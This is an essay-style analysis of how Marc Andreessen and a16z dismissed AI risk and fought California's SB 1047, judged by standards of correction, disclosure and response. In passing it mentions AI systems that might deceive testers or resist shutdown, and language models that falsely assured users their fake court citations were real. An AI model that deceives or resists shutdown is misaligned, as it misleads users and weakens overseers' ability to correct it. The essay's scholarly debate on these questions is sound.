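# Industry and venture-capital dismissals of AI risk: correction, disclosure and response to criticism

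## What standards can public commentary on AI risk be held to?

Since 2023, a number of technology investors and companies have argued publicly that fears about artificial intelligence (AI) are mistaken and that laws responding to those fears would do harm. The fears range from misuse, such as AI helping someone build a weapon, to advanced systems escaping human control and killing people on a large scale. The best-known dismissal came from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he wrote that AI is not "killer software and robots" of the kind "you see in the movies". In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" a few months later, he named "existential risk", the danger of human extinction or comparable ruin, as one label for a long "demoralization campaign" against technology, according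 to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*.

In 2024 the dispute centered on California's SB 1047, a bill introduced that February by state senator Scott Wiener that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, a16z launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. More than 130 startup founders and the startup incubator Y Combinator signed a letter against the bill, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Among prominent researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

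In *Lies and deception*, Lovely accused a16z, an opponent of California's AI safety bill, of "misleading claims and outright lies". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) was calmer in tone but listed four subjects on which opponents had misdescribed the bill. Judging such accusations fairly requires some agreement on what investors who write about AI owe their readers.

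### What a venture-capital firm is, and why AI law matters to it

A venture-capital firm raises a fund from outside investors, typically pension funds, university endowments and rich individuals, and uses it to buy shares in startups (young private companies), many of which it expects to fail. It gets money back at an "exit", when a larger company buys the startup or the startup lists its shares on a stock exchange. The firm usually charges its investors a yearly fee, often around 2% of the fund, and keeps a share of the profits, often around 20%. Its partners therefore get rich from the few companies that become very large.

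a16z managed $42 billion when the SB 1047 campaign began, according to Transformer. An older tally in Analytics India Magazine listed 1,416 investments and 203 exits. The firm warns on its website, for instance under *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook*, that investors in its funds may lose all the money they put in.

AI law can affect venture capital firms through the startups they fund. Safety testing and legal advice cost money, and a startup has less of it than Google. Many startups also build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A law that made developers answerable for what strangers do with such a model might persuade them to stop releasing it. In *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models*, a16z partners Casado and Wang (2023) wrote that most of the money from AI had so far gone to large incumbents such as Google or Meta, and that generative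 AI was the first real chance for startups to threaten them. An investor who believes this has a financial reason to fight any rule that he thinks will protect the incumbents. He may also know more than most people about what such a rule would cost a small company.

### Bovens on accountability

People use "accountability" loosely. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

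Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, had European Union officials in mind, but his definition applies more broadly. The forum can be a parliament, a court or a single journalist. The actor's obligation can be informal or voluntary. The consequence can be as mild as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, but some consequence must be possible, because that possibility separates being held to account from merely providing information. Bovens also excludes propaganda and any "monologue without engagement".

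On that definition a self-published essay involves no accountability at all, since nobody can oblige Andreessen to take questions about it and he holds no public office. Bovens's later *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can call someone to account, from accountability as a virtue, a standard for judging how public actors behave. The virtue still makes sense where the mechanism is missing, as it usually is for essays and manifestos.

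Two of Andreessen's own statements support applying the standard to him. He told the Stratechery podcast that he wrote the 2023 essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*), so he meant it to influence policy. In the manifesto, he attacked credentialed experts as "unelected, and unaccountable" and insulated from the consequences of their ideas, a passage that Fortune (2023) thought would amuse anyone who had watched Silicon Valley. By faulting others for being unaccountable, he accepted that accountability is a reasonable thing to want. People disagree about how much more one can fairly ask of an essayist or a lobbyist.

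### Longino on criticism

Bovens explains what it means to answer for one's conduct, and the philosopher of science Helen Longino explains why answering critics matters for knowledge. She summarises her view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002, revised 2025). She argues that data alone never single out one theory. Background assumptions connect the data to the theory, and some of these ultimately have no evidence behind them. No neutral party can settle which assumptions are right, so the only protection against personal or political preference is criticism from people who do not share those assumptions. This description fits arguments about AI risk rather well, since many of them concern systems that nobody has built.

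Longino sets four conditions that a community must meet for its criticism to work:

- It has venues where people can criticise one another.
- It takes criticism up, so that over time the spread of beliefs in the community shifts in response to the arguments.
- It has public standards, so that critics know what counts as a good objection.
- It grants "tempered equality" of intellectual authority: everyone begins with a claim to be heard, but people can lose equal standing if they fail to engage with criticism or respond to it.

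Longino's norms are conditions on communities, and Rolin (2021) explicitly separates them from the norms that individual scientists must follow. Only Longino's clause about losing equal standing applies to individuals. An author who ignores one critic has not broken any of her rules, and a healthy community can contain plenty of stubborn people. The encyclopedia entry describes a rival view, Miriam Solomon's, on which stubbornness can even help, because it keeps alive a theory whose evidence others have neglected.

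### Correction, disclosure and response

Bovens's and Longino's work together suggests three tests for public commentary. The tests matter because most readers cannot check most of what they read. The encyclopedia entry cites the philosopher John Hardwig on large physics experiments, in which no participant fully understands the evidence for the result and all must trust their colleagues' work. A newspaper reader has even less to go on when reading an essay about AI. The tests help that reader decide how far to trust the author, but they don't provide evidence about AI. Readers who can check a claim directly, for example by reading a bill, have little need of the tests.

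An author meets the standard of **correction** by fixing errors in the place where he made them. The standard combines Bovens's idea that a judgement should have consequences with Longino's idea of uptake. An author who corrects himself has shown that he pays attention to the facts and will accept a little embarrassment to get them right, though the rest of what he wrote may still be wrong. The standard can be applied only after somebody has established an error, so an essay with no corrections may be either careless or accurate. An author can also meet it too easily, by fixing a date and leaving the central mistake alone.

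**Disclosure** is whether an author tells readers about interests that bear on his argument. Bovens's actor must inform the forum before it can judge him, and Longino's critics cannot examine an assumption they do not know about. Disclosure helps readers decide what to check more closely, but it does not establish whether the argument is right. An investor with a billion dollars at stake can be right about a bill that a professor with no stake misreads. A missing disclosure is even weaker evidence against an argument when the interest is common knowledge, as it is when the founder of an investment firm publishes on the firm's website.

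**Response** means answering serious criticism on its substance. Bovens's forum can pose questions, and Longino's participants lose standing if they ignore them. This is the hardest test to apply, because a famous author attracts more critics than he could answer, many of them not worth answering, and a reply can be long and fluent but beside the point. The author should therefore be judged on whether he has answered the best objections, and identifying those takes some judgement. Answering them does not win the argument, and an author who leaves them unanswered may still turn out to have been right, but the objections stand until someone answers them.

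### Checkable claims, forecasts and value judgements

Correction makes sense only for statements that can be wrong in a way somebody could demonstrate. Three invented sentences show the range:

- *Checkable claim:* "Section 4 of the bill requires a state licence before any company may train an AI model." Anyone with the bill can find out whether this is true.
- *Forecast:* "Rules like these will sooner or later drive AI companies out of the state." No document can refute it, and since it has no date and no measure, events will have trouble refuting it too.
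- *Value judgement:* "A society should accept some danger from new technology for the sake of faster growth." People can argue against this, but nobody can issue a correction.

A forecast can be checked if it includes a number and a deadline, and the deadline has passed. For example, if a commentator predicts that half of a state's AI companies will leave within three years, someone can count how many have left once the three years are up.

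Real sentences tend to mix these kinds of claim. Andreessen's line about killer robots is phrased as a plain fact, but it is largely a forecast about what future systems will do. Critics mix them as well. *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024) labelled as false the claim that SB 1047 would push companies out of California because it would cover only developers located there. The part about coverage can be checked against the bill. Wiener pointed out that it applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters, and if he read the text correctly, that part of the claim is false. Whether companies would have left anyway is a forecast. Wiener replied that San Francisco's technology scene had recovered after similar predictions, which is a decent argument but doesn't refute the forecast.

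### Where a statement appears

Expectations about correction differ a good deal from one kind of publication to another. In outline, and with exceptions everywhere, they look like this:

| Venue | Who can question the author | What usually happens to an error |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific journal | Referees beforehand, other researchers afterwards | The journal publishes a correction or retraction and links it to the paper |
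| Newspaper | Editors, readers, the people in the story | The paper amends the article and adds a note |
| Company blog | Anyone, but the company need not reply | The company edits the page, adds a note, deletes it or does nothing |
| Lobbying letter | The official who receives it, and the public if someone releases it | No set procedure; the other side writes a rebuttal |
| Evidence to a parliament | Committee members | The witness can write to the committee, which can publish the correction |

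Giving evidence to a parliamentary committee comes closest to meeting Bovens's full definition of accountability. The committee is a forum in his sense, it can question witnesses, and in many countries a witness who knowingly misleads it risks a penalty.

Formal correction procedures can be slow. Andrew Wakefield claimed in 1998 to have found a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the debunking took twelve years. The same entry discusses David Hull's argument that scientists stay honest because they have reputations to lose, and the reply that this threat works only if cheats are likely to be caught. The reply applies equally to investors, since a firm's reputation does not suffer from a false statement about a bill if nobody checks the statement against the bill.

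The company blog is at the other end of the range. In the footer of the manifesto's page, a16z states that it "makes no representations about the enduring accuracy" of the information. The footer is still legible in a copy that the artist Ben Grosser mostly blacked out. Lawyers write such footers to limit liability, so it would be unfair to read this one as an admission, though a16z is still telling readers not to expect upkeep. A blog is, however, the easiest of these places to correct, because the company controls the page.

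With lobbying letters, correction takes the form of an exchange. Wiener wrote to Y Combinator and a16z on 1 July 2024, and a16z answered on 2 August with a 14-page letter, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to AI Bill 1047* (2024) reported that in this letter a16z's chief legal officer accused Wiener in turn of making legal claims "inconsistent with a plain reading" of his own bill. Neither side had a duty to amend what it had already published, but both letters are public, so an outsider can check them against the bill.

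### Judging a claim by its own date

That comparison requires the version of SB 1047 that was current when the claim was made, because lawmakers amended the bill repeatedly during the debate. In fairness, the claim should also be judged by what its author could have known at the time.

Checking claims against the bill's text at the time sometimes counts against the bill's opponents. Some of them said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that their models could never cause a catastrophe, and researchers at Caltech called such confidence virtually impossible. Brookings found that when the Caltech letter came out, the bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Legislators later replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", and the final bill no longer contains the sentence that contradicted the opponents' claim.

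Judging critics by the version of a bill they were commenting on can also protect them. Early drafts of California's SB 1047 defined a covered model only by the computing power used in training, and lawmakers later added a cost threshold. A warning that the bill might one day catch small companies as computing got cheaper was therefore more reasonable before that change than after it. Fei-Fei Li's objection is harder to judge. She said that the bill's shutdown requirement, the "kill switch", would destroy open-source AI, since developers cannot switch off a model that others have already downloaded. An amendment of 20 June had limited the requirement to copies of a model "controlled by a developer", but another phrase still applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. Only the final amendments fixed this. Brookings called the case ambiguous, which seems right given the text Li had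 at the time.

Applying the rule to forecasts means checking whether the author claimed more confidence than the evidence at the time supported, regardless of the outcome. An author therefore gets no credit for a lucky guess and doesn't need to apologize for an honest estimate that turned out wrong.

On 1 January 2026, a16z reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast episode from October 2023, and told readers when it had first aired. What the two men said should still be judged on the evidence available in 2023. But the firm chose to republish the episode in 2026, and it should have added a note then if anything checkable in it had gone out of date.

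## What do Andreessen's essay and manifesto argue about AI risk?

a16z published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023 and the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on 16 October. The essay runs to nearly 7,000 words, and Andreessen spells out several of its arguments step by step. The manifesto, at about 5,200 words, is closer to a creed, and many of its sentences begin "We believe". It contains one real argument about AI risk, which works only if the essay was right.

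Andreessen opens the essay with the benefits he expects from AI. He predicts that every child will have an AI tutor and every adult an AI assistant, each "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable, infinitely helpful". He also predicts that generals will have AI advisers that help them avoid needless bloodshed, and that people will cure all diseases and travel to the stars. He concludes that developing and spreading AI is a moral obligation.

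Andreessen attributes the fear of AI to "moral panic", an irrational contagion of the kind that greeted electric lighting, cars and radio, and he recommends the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old alarms about new technology. He concedes that many new technologies have had bad outcomes and that a panic can grow around a legitimate concern. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, asked whether anyone had ever predicted a technology's harms correctly and, if so, where those people were in the Archive. Jacobs's question is fair, because a collection of false alarms can't show how often alarms turn out to be false.

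### The five fears

Andreessen responds to five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four and accepts the last. His answer on extinction drew the most criticism, so this section covers it after the others.

Andreessen uses "ruined society" to mean one that AI has damaged with hate speech and misinformation. He replies that "alignment", the effort to make AI act on human values, requires somebody to pick those values, and he expects a narrow class of Americans on the coasts to do it. He accepts that every platform needs some limits, for instance on child pornography. But he says that on social media, rules against plainly terrible content grew into demands for ever wider censorship, and he calls this slippery slope "an inevitability". Jacobs objected that none of this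 addresses whether AI will cause social harm. He's right, because misinformation can still do harm even though censors may well be worse.

On jobs, Andreessen accuses the pessimists of the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does is lost to people. He reasons that machines let firms produce more with less, which lowers prices. Customers then spend the savings on other things, which creates work for the people who make them. Workers with better tools also produce more, so employers competing for them pay more. He adds that by late 2019, after two decades of warnings about outsourcing and automation, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever.

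Jacobs liked this part of the essay because it addresses the question, though he noted that old jobs do disappear and the new ones may be less satisfying. The argument is weakest in the case people fear most, an AI that can do everything a worker can. Andreessen predicts that prices would then drop to almost nothing, demand would explode, and entrepreneurs would hire people and AI as fast as possible. But his account of wages depends on what a worker adds to production. If a machine can do the new jobs too, and more cheaply, employers have little reason to pay a person more than the machine costs, and people would need a source of spending power other than wages.

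Andreessen answers the concern about inequality by arguing that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to everybody. His example is Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car, used the proceeds to develop cheaper models, and made Elon Musk the richest man in the world. That example rather undermines his argument, because it shows a large shareholder becoming that rich while the product spread to more people. Andreessen also says that customers capture most of the value a technology creates. That may be true, but the wealth gap can still widen while customers become better off.

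Andreessen agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He thinks a ban is futile because AI is only "math and code" and already as freely available as air, and he argues that stopping its spread would take a totalitarian state. He proposes instead that governments enforce existing laws, since he knows of no proposed bad use of AI that isn't already a crime, and that they work with companies to use AI for defense, for example against hackers and biological attacks. These proposals are the most practical part of the essay, but he gives no reason to expect defense to keep pace with attack. Prosecuting whoever made a bioweapon would also do little to remedy the harm once it had been used.

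Andreessen adds that the greatest danger is China achieving global dominance in AI. He therefore wants companies large and small to build AI as fast as they can, with no regulatory barriers to open source.

### The "category error"

A category error is the mistake of giving something a property that things of its kind cannot have, as when someone asks what the number seven weighs. Andreessen thinks that "AI will decide to kill humanity" is a mistake of this sort. In steps, his argument goes:

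1. Humans and animals have drives because billions of years of evolution prepared them to fight for survival.
2. AI did not evolve. It is mathematics and code that people build, own, use and control.
3. So AI is not alive, and because it is not alive it has no wants or goals.
4. Something without wants or goals cannot decide to kill anybody.
5. So the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity is a category error.

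Andreessen says that AI won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". Two years later he was still arguing that AI is best understood as code, according to the episode summary for *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025).

Andreessen's argument is weak where it moves from the widely accepted claim that today's AI is not alive to the claim that it has no goals. He gives no reason to think that only evolution can produce goal-directed behavior. Developers train an AI system by adjusting it repeatedly until it scores better on some objective, and the resulting system can behave as if it had a goal. A chess program has no desire to win, but it picks moves that beat its opponent, and if the opponent blocks one plan it finds another. Whether training could produce systems with dangerous goals is an empirical question, and the fact that AI is made of code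 does not settle it.

Something can cause harm without being alive or wanting anything. A virus wants nothing, and biologists disagree about whether it is alive. A self-driving car has no wish to hurt anyone either, but the media scholar Dave Karpf described one, operated by the company Cruise, that hit a pedestrian and drove another 20 feet before it stopped.

Under the heading "Will AI Kill Us All?", Andreessen doesn't explain why an AI system would be unlikely to kill us by malfunctioning, or by following badly chosen instructions very competently. If he meant only that AI would not *decide* to kill us, he may be right, at least if deciding requires something like a conscious wish, but the heading is broader than that.

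Jacobs also noticed that Andreessen's essay describes AI as compassionate at the start, but a few pages later as just code that doesn't want anything. Andreessen could reply that "compassionate" is a figure of speech for how the AI tutor behaves. But then the people he criticizes can use "wants" in the same way, for a system that behaves as though it wants something, and his argument no longer applies to them.

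### Patel on control

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen in February 2023, published *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* on 13 June, a week after the essay. Patel objected to Andreessen's description of AI as "controlled". He called it "obviously false" that you will completely control any system you build, and said that a hacker like Andreessen should know that. He wrote that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down, and that the biologists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not want to release a pandemic. Whether the Covid pandemic started in that laboratory remains in dispute, so Chernobyl is the better example.

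I think "control" has two senses here. People control AI in the sense that they own it and can decide to run it, just as the Soviet state controlled its power stations, but that doesn't mean the system will do only what they intend. As a small example, Jacobs noted that language models had generated fake court decisions and false assurances that they were real, though nobody had designed them to. Andreessen's own forecasts strengthen the objection. If AI is going to advise generals and help cure every disease, then, as Patel put it, we are talking about something potentially more powerful than any human, and losing control of it would matter much more than losing control of a toaster.

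Still, Patel's examples don't show that AI is likely to kill everybody. Chernobyl was a disaster, but humanity survived it. Getting from "we may not fully control it" to "it may kill us all" also requires showing that the systems will become capable enough, that they would act against people on a huge scale, and that nobody could stop them in time. Patel's objection shows that Andreessen's certainty is unjustified, but not how large the risk is.

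Several readers defended Andreessen in the comments on Patel's post, and some argued the case better than he had. One wrote that AI is a buzzword for programs that run statistical models, and that there was no basis for thinking such programs were on a path to far outpace humans. He said that imagining a dangerous program doesn't show that anyone could build it. Bombs and viruses are known to be dangerous, he argued, so comparing AI to them assumes the point in dispute, and regulating AI on such grounds would be like regulating airlines to prevent warp-drive accidents. Another reader pointed out that Andreessen had written about AI that would augment human intelligence and had not predicted superhuman AI.

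This differs from the category-error argument. These readers were saying that dangerous AI was a long way off or might be impossible, which is a claim about what systems can do. People can recheck that claim every year as the systems change, and a defense that was reasonable in 2023 may not stay reasonable. The claim also fits the essay badly, because Andreessen expects AI to help with interstellar travel and so can hardly argue that it is just a modest statistical tool.

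One commenter suggested that Andreessen doesn't engage with the arguments for AI risk because he regards AI safety people as a religious cult, and you can't argue with a cult. Another replied that even if everyone who believes in the risk belonged to a cult, Andreessen would still have to explain why AI won't kill us.

*Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder on the blog of Point Nine, another venture-capital firm, similarly complained that Andreessen's only statement on the issue itself was that AI has no wants or goals because it's not alive. That's a little unfair, because Andreessen also asked his opponents what would prove them wrong.

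### The demand for a testable hypothesis

Andreessen asks three questions of people who fear extinction: what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that we were getting into a danger zone. He says they mostly reply "You can't prove it won't happen!" The argument behind the questions is roughly this:

1. A scientific position includes a hypothesis that somebody can test, and its supporters can say what would falsify it.
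2. People who warn about killer AI have no such hypothesis, and cannot say how we would recognize the danger as it approached.
3. So their position is not scientific.
4. An unscientific position cannot justify extreme measures such as banning AI development or bombing data centers.

Andreessen leaves the last step mostly implied. His mention of bombing refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Jacobs objected that Andreessen was treating one of the most extreme critics of AI as typical.

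Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is reasonable, and anyone who wants a law should be able to say what a danger zone looks like. It is a strong objection to the bare claim that AI will one day kill everyone, which can never turn out false because it has no date. The objection is weaker against the smaller claims behind that fear, because researchers can test them by experiment. These claims are that a trained system can pursue aims its developers did not intend, that it might deceive the people testing it, and that it might resist a shutdown.

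Andreessen's own forecast, that "AI will never kill humanity", is for practical purposes as untestable as the one he attacks. In strict logic it has a slight advantage, because a single event would falsify it, but that event is human extinction, which would leave nobody to record the result. He doesn't say what he would expect to see if he were wrong, or what an AI system would have to do before he stopped comparing it to a toaster. He also gives no date or measure for his predictions that a world full of AI will be much safer, or that technology "never will" destroy jobs.

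In the Scanalyst forum thread *Marc Andreessen*, a reader made a related complaint about the manifesto, in which Andreessen says he believes in "the actual Scientific Method". The reader could not take Andreessen and his allies seriously because they proposed no way to discipline their own social theory.

The implied last step is also a problem, because governments often have to act before anyone can run the decisive test. A town may build a flood wall without knowing which year the river will rise, though it has at least looked at the river. But Andreessen is right that "you can't prove it won't happen" is a terrible argument on its own, since people could use it to ban almost any new technology.

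The objection that claims about AI risk can't be tested has stayed in use longer than the toaster comparison. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raised it again in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, on the website of their company, Mechanize. They were responding to critics who had told them that their work would destroy the world, and they complained that AI safety has no standard argument and no single text that they could answer. When somebody reposted the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader replied that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated people who insist that only empirical evidence counts.

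### Baptists and Bootleggers

Andreessen borrows this part of his argument from economists, who took the names from American Prohibition. It is his account of who wants AI regulation and what will come of it:

1. Movements for new rules contain "Baptists", who sincerely believe that the rules will prevent disaster, and "Bootleggers", who will make money from them.
2. The Bootleggers usually win, because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act to rein in the big banks, and the same banks are now much larger.
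3. AI has sincere believers in the danger, and it also has chief executives who would gain from rules that keep out startups and open-source competitors.
4. So AI regulation will end up protecting a cartel of big companies, whatever the sincere people intended.

Big companies often shape regulation to suit themselves, and anyone who drafts an AI law should worry about that. But the argument is about the effects of regulation, and a bad law is not evidence that the danger it was meant to address is imaginary. Andreessen more or less grants this when he writes that the Bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right".

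He also says, correctly, that it isn't enough to impugn people's motives and that we should consider the arguments of both groups "on their merits". But in his answer on extinction, he says his opponents are so extreme that he will question their motives after all. He argues that some AI developers who express fear are really boasting about how important their work is, that professional AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers", and that AI risk has become a cult. He tries to show the last of these by inserting the beliefs of "AI risk doomers" into Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the expectation of a coming total transformation of society.

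All three could be true and AI could still be dangerous. The point about pay is particularly weak, since we pay oncologists to worry about cancer and nobody treats their salaries as evidence that cancer is harmless. The same point would also apply to Andreessen, who ends the essay by saying that he and his firm are thrilled to back AI engineers.

Where Andreessen mentions people "paid to attack AI by their universities", he linked to a Stanford announcement about a new report. Jacobs followed the link, found that the researchers had described many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern, and called Andreessen's description a lie. The link isn't proof that Andreessen meant to deceive, but if Jacobs summarized the announcement correctly, the description is wrong. Jacobs is a useful witness because he also saw no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, but still thought Andreessen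 had no rational response to the claim.

### The manifesto's enemies

"Existential risk" is one of a dozen names that Andreessen gives to the six-decade "demoralization campaign". 404 Media quoted the whole list:

- "existential risk"
- "sustainability"
- "ESG" (environmental, social and governance standards for companies)
- "Sustainable Development Goals"
- "social responsibility"
- "stakeholder capitalism"
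- "Precautionary Principle"
- "trust and safety" (the technology industry's term for its work against abuse and harmful content)
- "tech ethics"
- "risk management"
- "de-growth"
- "the limits of growth"

In the manifesto, Andreessen says the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and that many of these ideas derive from Communism. He later adds stagnation, bureaucracy, monopolies and cartels to the list. He singles out the Precautionary Principle, broadly the view that one should hold back a technology while its dangers are uncertain. He calls it deeply immoral and claims it would have prevented nearly all progress since humans first used fire.

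Andreessen's manifesto gives no specific argument against the idea of existential risk. It lists the term as an enemy alongside ESG and the United Nations' development goals, and a reader who dislikes those may come to dislike it too. But even if ESG ratings are worthless, that is no evidence about AI. The list also includes "risk management", which is especially odd because four months earlier Andreessen had urged governments to prepare defenses against AI-assisted hacking and biological attack.

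Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, argued that risk management and tech ethics need not stop anybody from pursuing abundance, and can shape how a society gets there. He accused Andreessen of attacking straw men, though he admitted that a few people do see AI as entirely negative. His example was Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who in Meyer's account saw no positive use for generative AI. Meyer understood why Andreessen wanted to hit back, but complained that he had also attacked everyone whose views fell between the two extremes.

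The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, called himself a techno-optimist too. He took optimism to mean working for a good future, and he objected to Andreessen treating the risks as the enemy.

### "A form of murder"

The manifesto's one argument about AI risk takes up two sentences. Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths which a prevented AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". The reasoning goes:

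1. AI can save lives, because medicine is in "the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together.
2. Slowing AI down delays those benefits.
3. So some people will die who would otherwise have lived.
4. Whoever slowed AI down is responsible for those deaths in much the way a murderer is.

Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) calls Andreessen an iconic thinker but says he went too far. Meyer asked whether anyone was seriously calling to slow AI in science and medicine, and also asked about the lives that AI might end.

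Meyer's second question is central, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose AI would save *L* lives a year, and a law delays it by *d* years. About *L* × *d* people then die whom AI would have saved. Suppose the delay also lowers the probability that AI kills everyone by *q*. With *N* people alive, that saves *q* × *N* lives on average. The delay therefore saves more lives than it loses whenever *q* is greater than *L* × *d* / *N*.

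If, to use invented numbers, AI would save a million lives a year and eight billion people are alive, a one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 8,000. Somebody who thinks a year of safety work would cut that chance from 5% to 4% will find the delay overwhelmingly worthwhile. But anyone who agrees with Andreessen that the danger is a category error will see no risk to reduce, only the deaths caused by waiting. Whether delay is worthwhile therefore depends almost entirely on whether the essay's argument about extinction is sound.

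This calculation is easy to abuse, since even a tiny made-up probability multiplied by eight billion will outweigh almost anything. A delay might also fail to reduce the risk, for instance if less careful developers elsewhere carried on. Andreessen would probably make this argument, given his views on China. Some people also reject the premise that AI is so powerful. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described a camp of critics, many of them academics, who dismissed both the optimists and the people calling for a pause as "AI hype".

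The word "murder" is also a problem. When a regulator demands another year of trials for a drug that turns out to work, some patients die who would have lived, but few people would call the regulator a murderer, because the same rule keeps harmful drugs off the market. And if failing to bring a life-saving AI into existence is a form of murder, a venture-capital firm that turns down a promising medical startup could be guilty of it too.

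Karpf applied the murder line to the Cruise collision. Cruise lied to regulators about the accident, and Karpf imagined Andreessen saying that the company had behaved badly but that the regulators were doing much worse by slowing self-driving cars down. Andreessen didn't say this about Cruise, though the phrase "any deceleration" leaves him little room for exceptions. The view Karpf was mocking has some merit, because if self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers, keeping them off the road leads to more deaths. But regulators have to find out whether the cars do crash less often, and they can't if the company lies to them.

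### Which statements could someone check?

The table sorts the main statements in both texts into checkable claims, forecasts and value judgements.

| Statement | Kind | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| The banks that were "too big to fail" in 2008 are much larger now | Checkable | The banks' accounts |
| By late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever | Checkable | Employment and wage statistics |
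| Stanford's researchers were paid to attack AI | Checkable | The announcement he linked to |
| Nobody has proposed a bad use of AI that isn't already illegal | Checkable, though he says only that he isn't aware of one | The proposed uses and the criminal law |
| "AI alignment" is the term of people worried about social harms, not extinction | Checkable | Earlier writing by researchers who feared extinction |
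| The Precautionary Principle was invented to stop nuclear power | Checkable | The history of the principle |
| AI will not kill us | Forecast | Experiments on AI systems could make it more or less likely |
| Technology will never destroy jobs overall | Forecast | Employment figures, but he sets no date |
| A world full of AI will be much safer | Forecast | Nothing definite, since he names no measure of safety |
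| Any deceleration of AI will cost lives | Forecast | The size of the benefits and of the risks |
| Developing AI is a moral obligation | Value judgement | Argument |
| Slowing AI is a form of murder | Value judgement, resting on a forecast | Argument, and whether the forecast holds |
| Existential risk and risk management are enemies | Value judgement | Argument |

The essay's central claim, that AI has no wants or goals, is the hardest to classify. If "want" implies feeling, Andreessen is making a philosophical claim about what machines can be, and no document will refute it. If it means behaving as though one had a goal, researchers can test the claim on AI systems. He relies on the philosophical reading to call the fear a category error, but only the behavioral reading would reassure anybody, because a system that pursued a harmful goal without feeling anything would be just as dangerous.

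## Did Andreessen answer his critics or revise his claims?

In the month after he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen talked about AI on at least four long podcasts. A partner at his own firm hosted one and outsiders hosted the other three, so he did face some questioning.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, from the end of June 2023, Andreessen also told Ben Thompson, who writes a newsletter on the technology business, that people in the industry "have a responsibility to explain ourselves". That amounts to accepting the first part of Bovens's definition of accountability. He added that people who run companies, invest in them or sit on their boards face consequences for what they say, while everyone else is free to be as inflammatory or incorrect as they like. The consequences he had in mind come from colleagues, portfolio companies and financial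 regulators, who will notice if he says something careless about a company but have little reason to care whether he is right about human extinction.

### Fridman and Harris

The computer scientist Lex Fridman released his episode on 21 June. A transcript excerpt on the summary site Glasp, titled *Marc Andreessen*, opens with the claim that senior scientists have a "catastrophically bad" record of moral judgment about how people use their work. The excerpt doesn't label the speaker, but Andreessen made the same argument to Thompson that month. He uses it to answer people who point out that some of AI's inventors are afraid of it. His example was the nuclear physicists who campaigned against nuclear weapons and nuclear power. He said they were very good at physics and terrible at predicting what their inventions would do to society.

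That's a fair warning against believing someone because he is eminent, but it doesn't address his reasons. The analogy with physicists is also imperfect. Whether a nuclear arsenal makes the world safer is a question about governments, on which physicists have no special knowledge. But the inventors of AI ought to know more than most people about whether a trained system will do what its developers intended, since that is partly a technical question.

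A week after Fridman's episode, Andreessen went on the podcast of Sam Harris, an author who had warned in a 2016 TED talk that people could lose control of superhuman AI. In *Debating the Future of AI*, Harris (2023) lists the episode's topics, which include the significance of evolution, the alignment problem, AI in war and the regulation of AI. Evolution is the first step of Andreessen's category-error argument, so he was willing to discuss the foundation of his case with someone who had publicly argued the other side.

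### Thompson's objections

Thompson told his readers that he generally agreed with Andreessen and that his pushback might not satisfy everyone. Andreessen had asked beforehand only that they avoid partisan politics. Thompson raised most of the objections a critic would have wanted, but he often did not challenge the answers.

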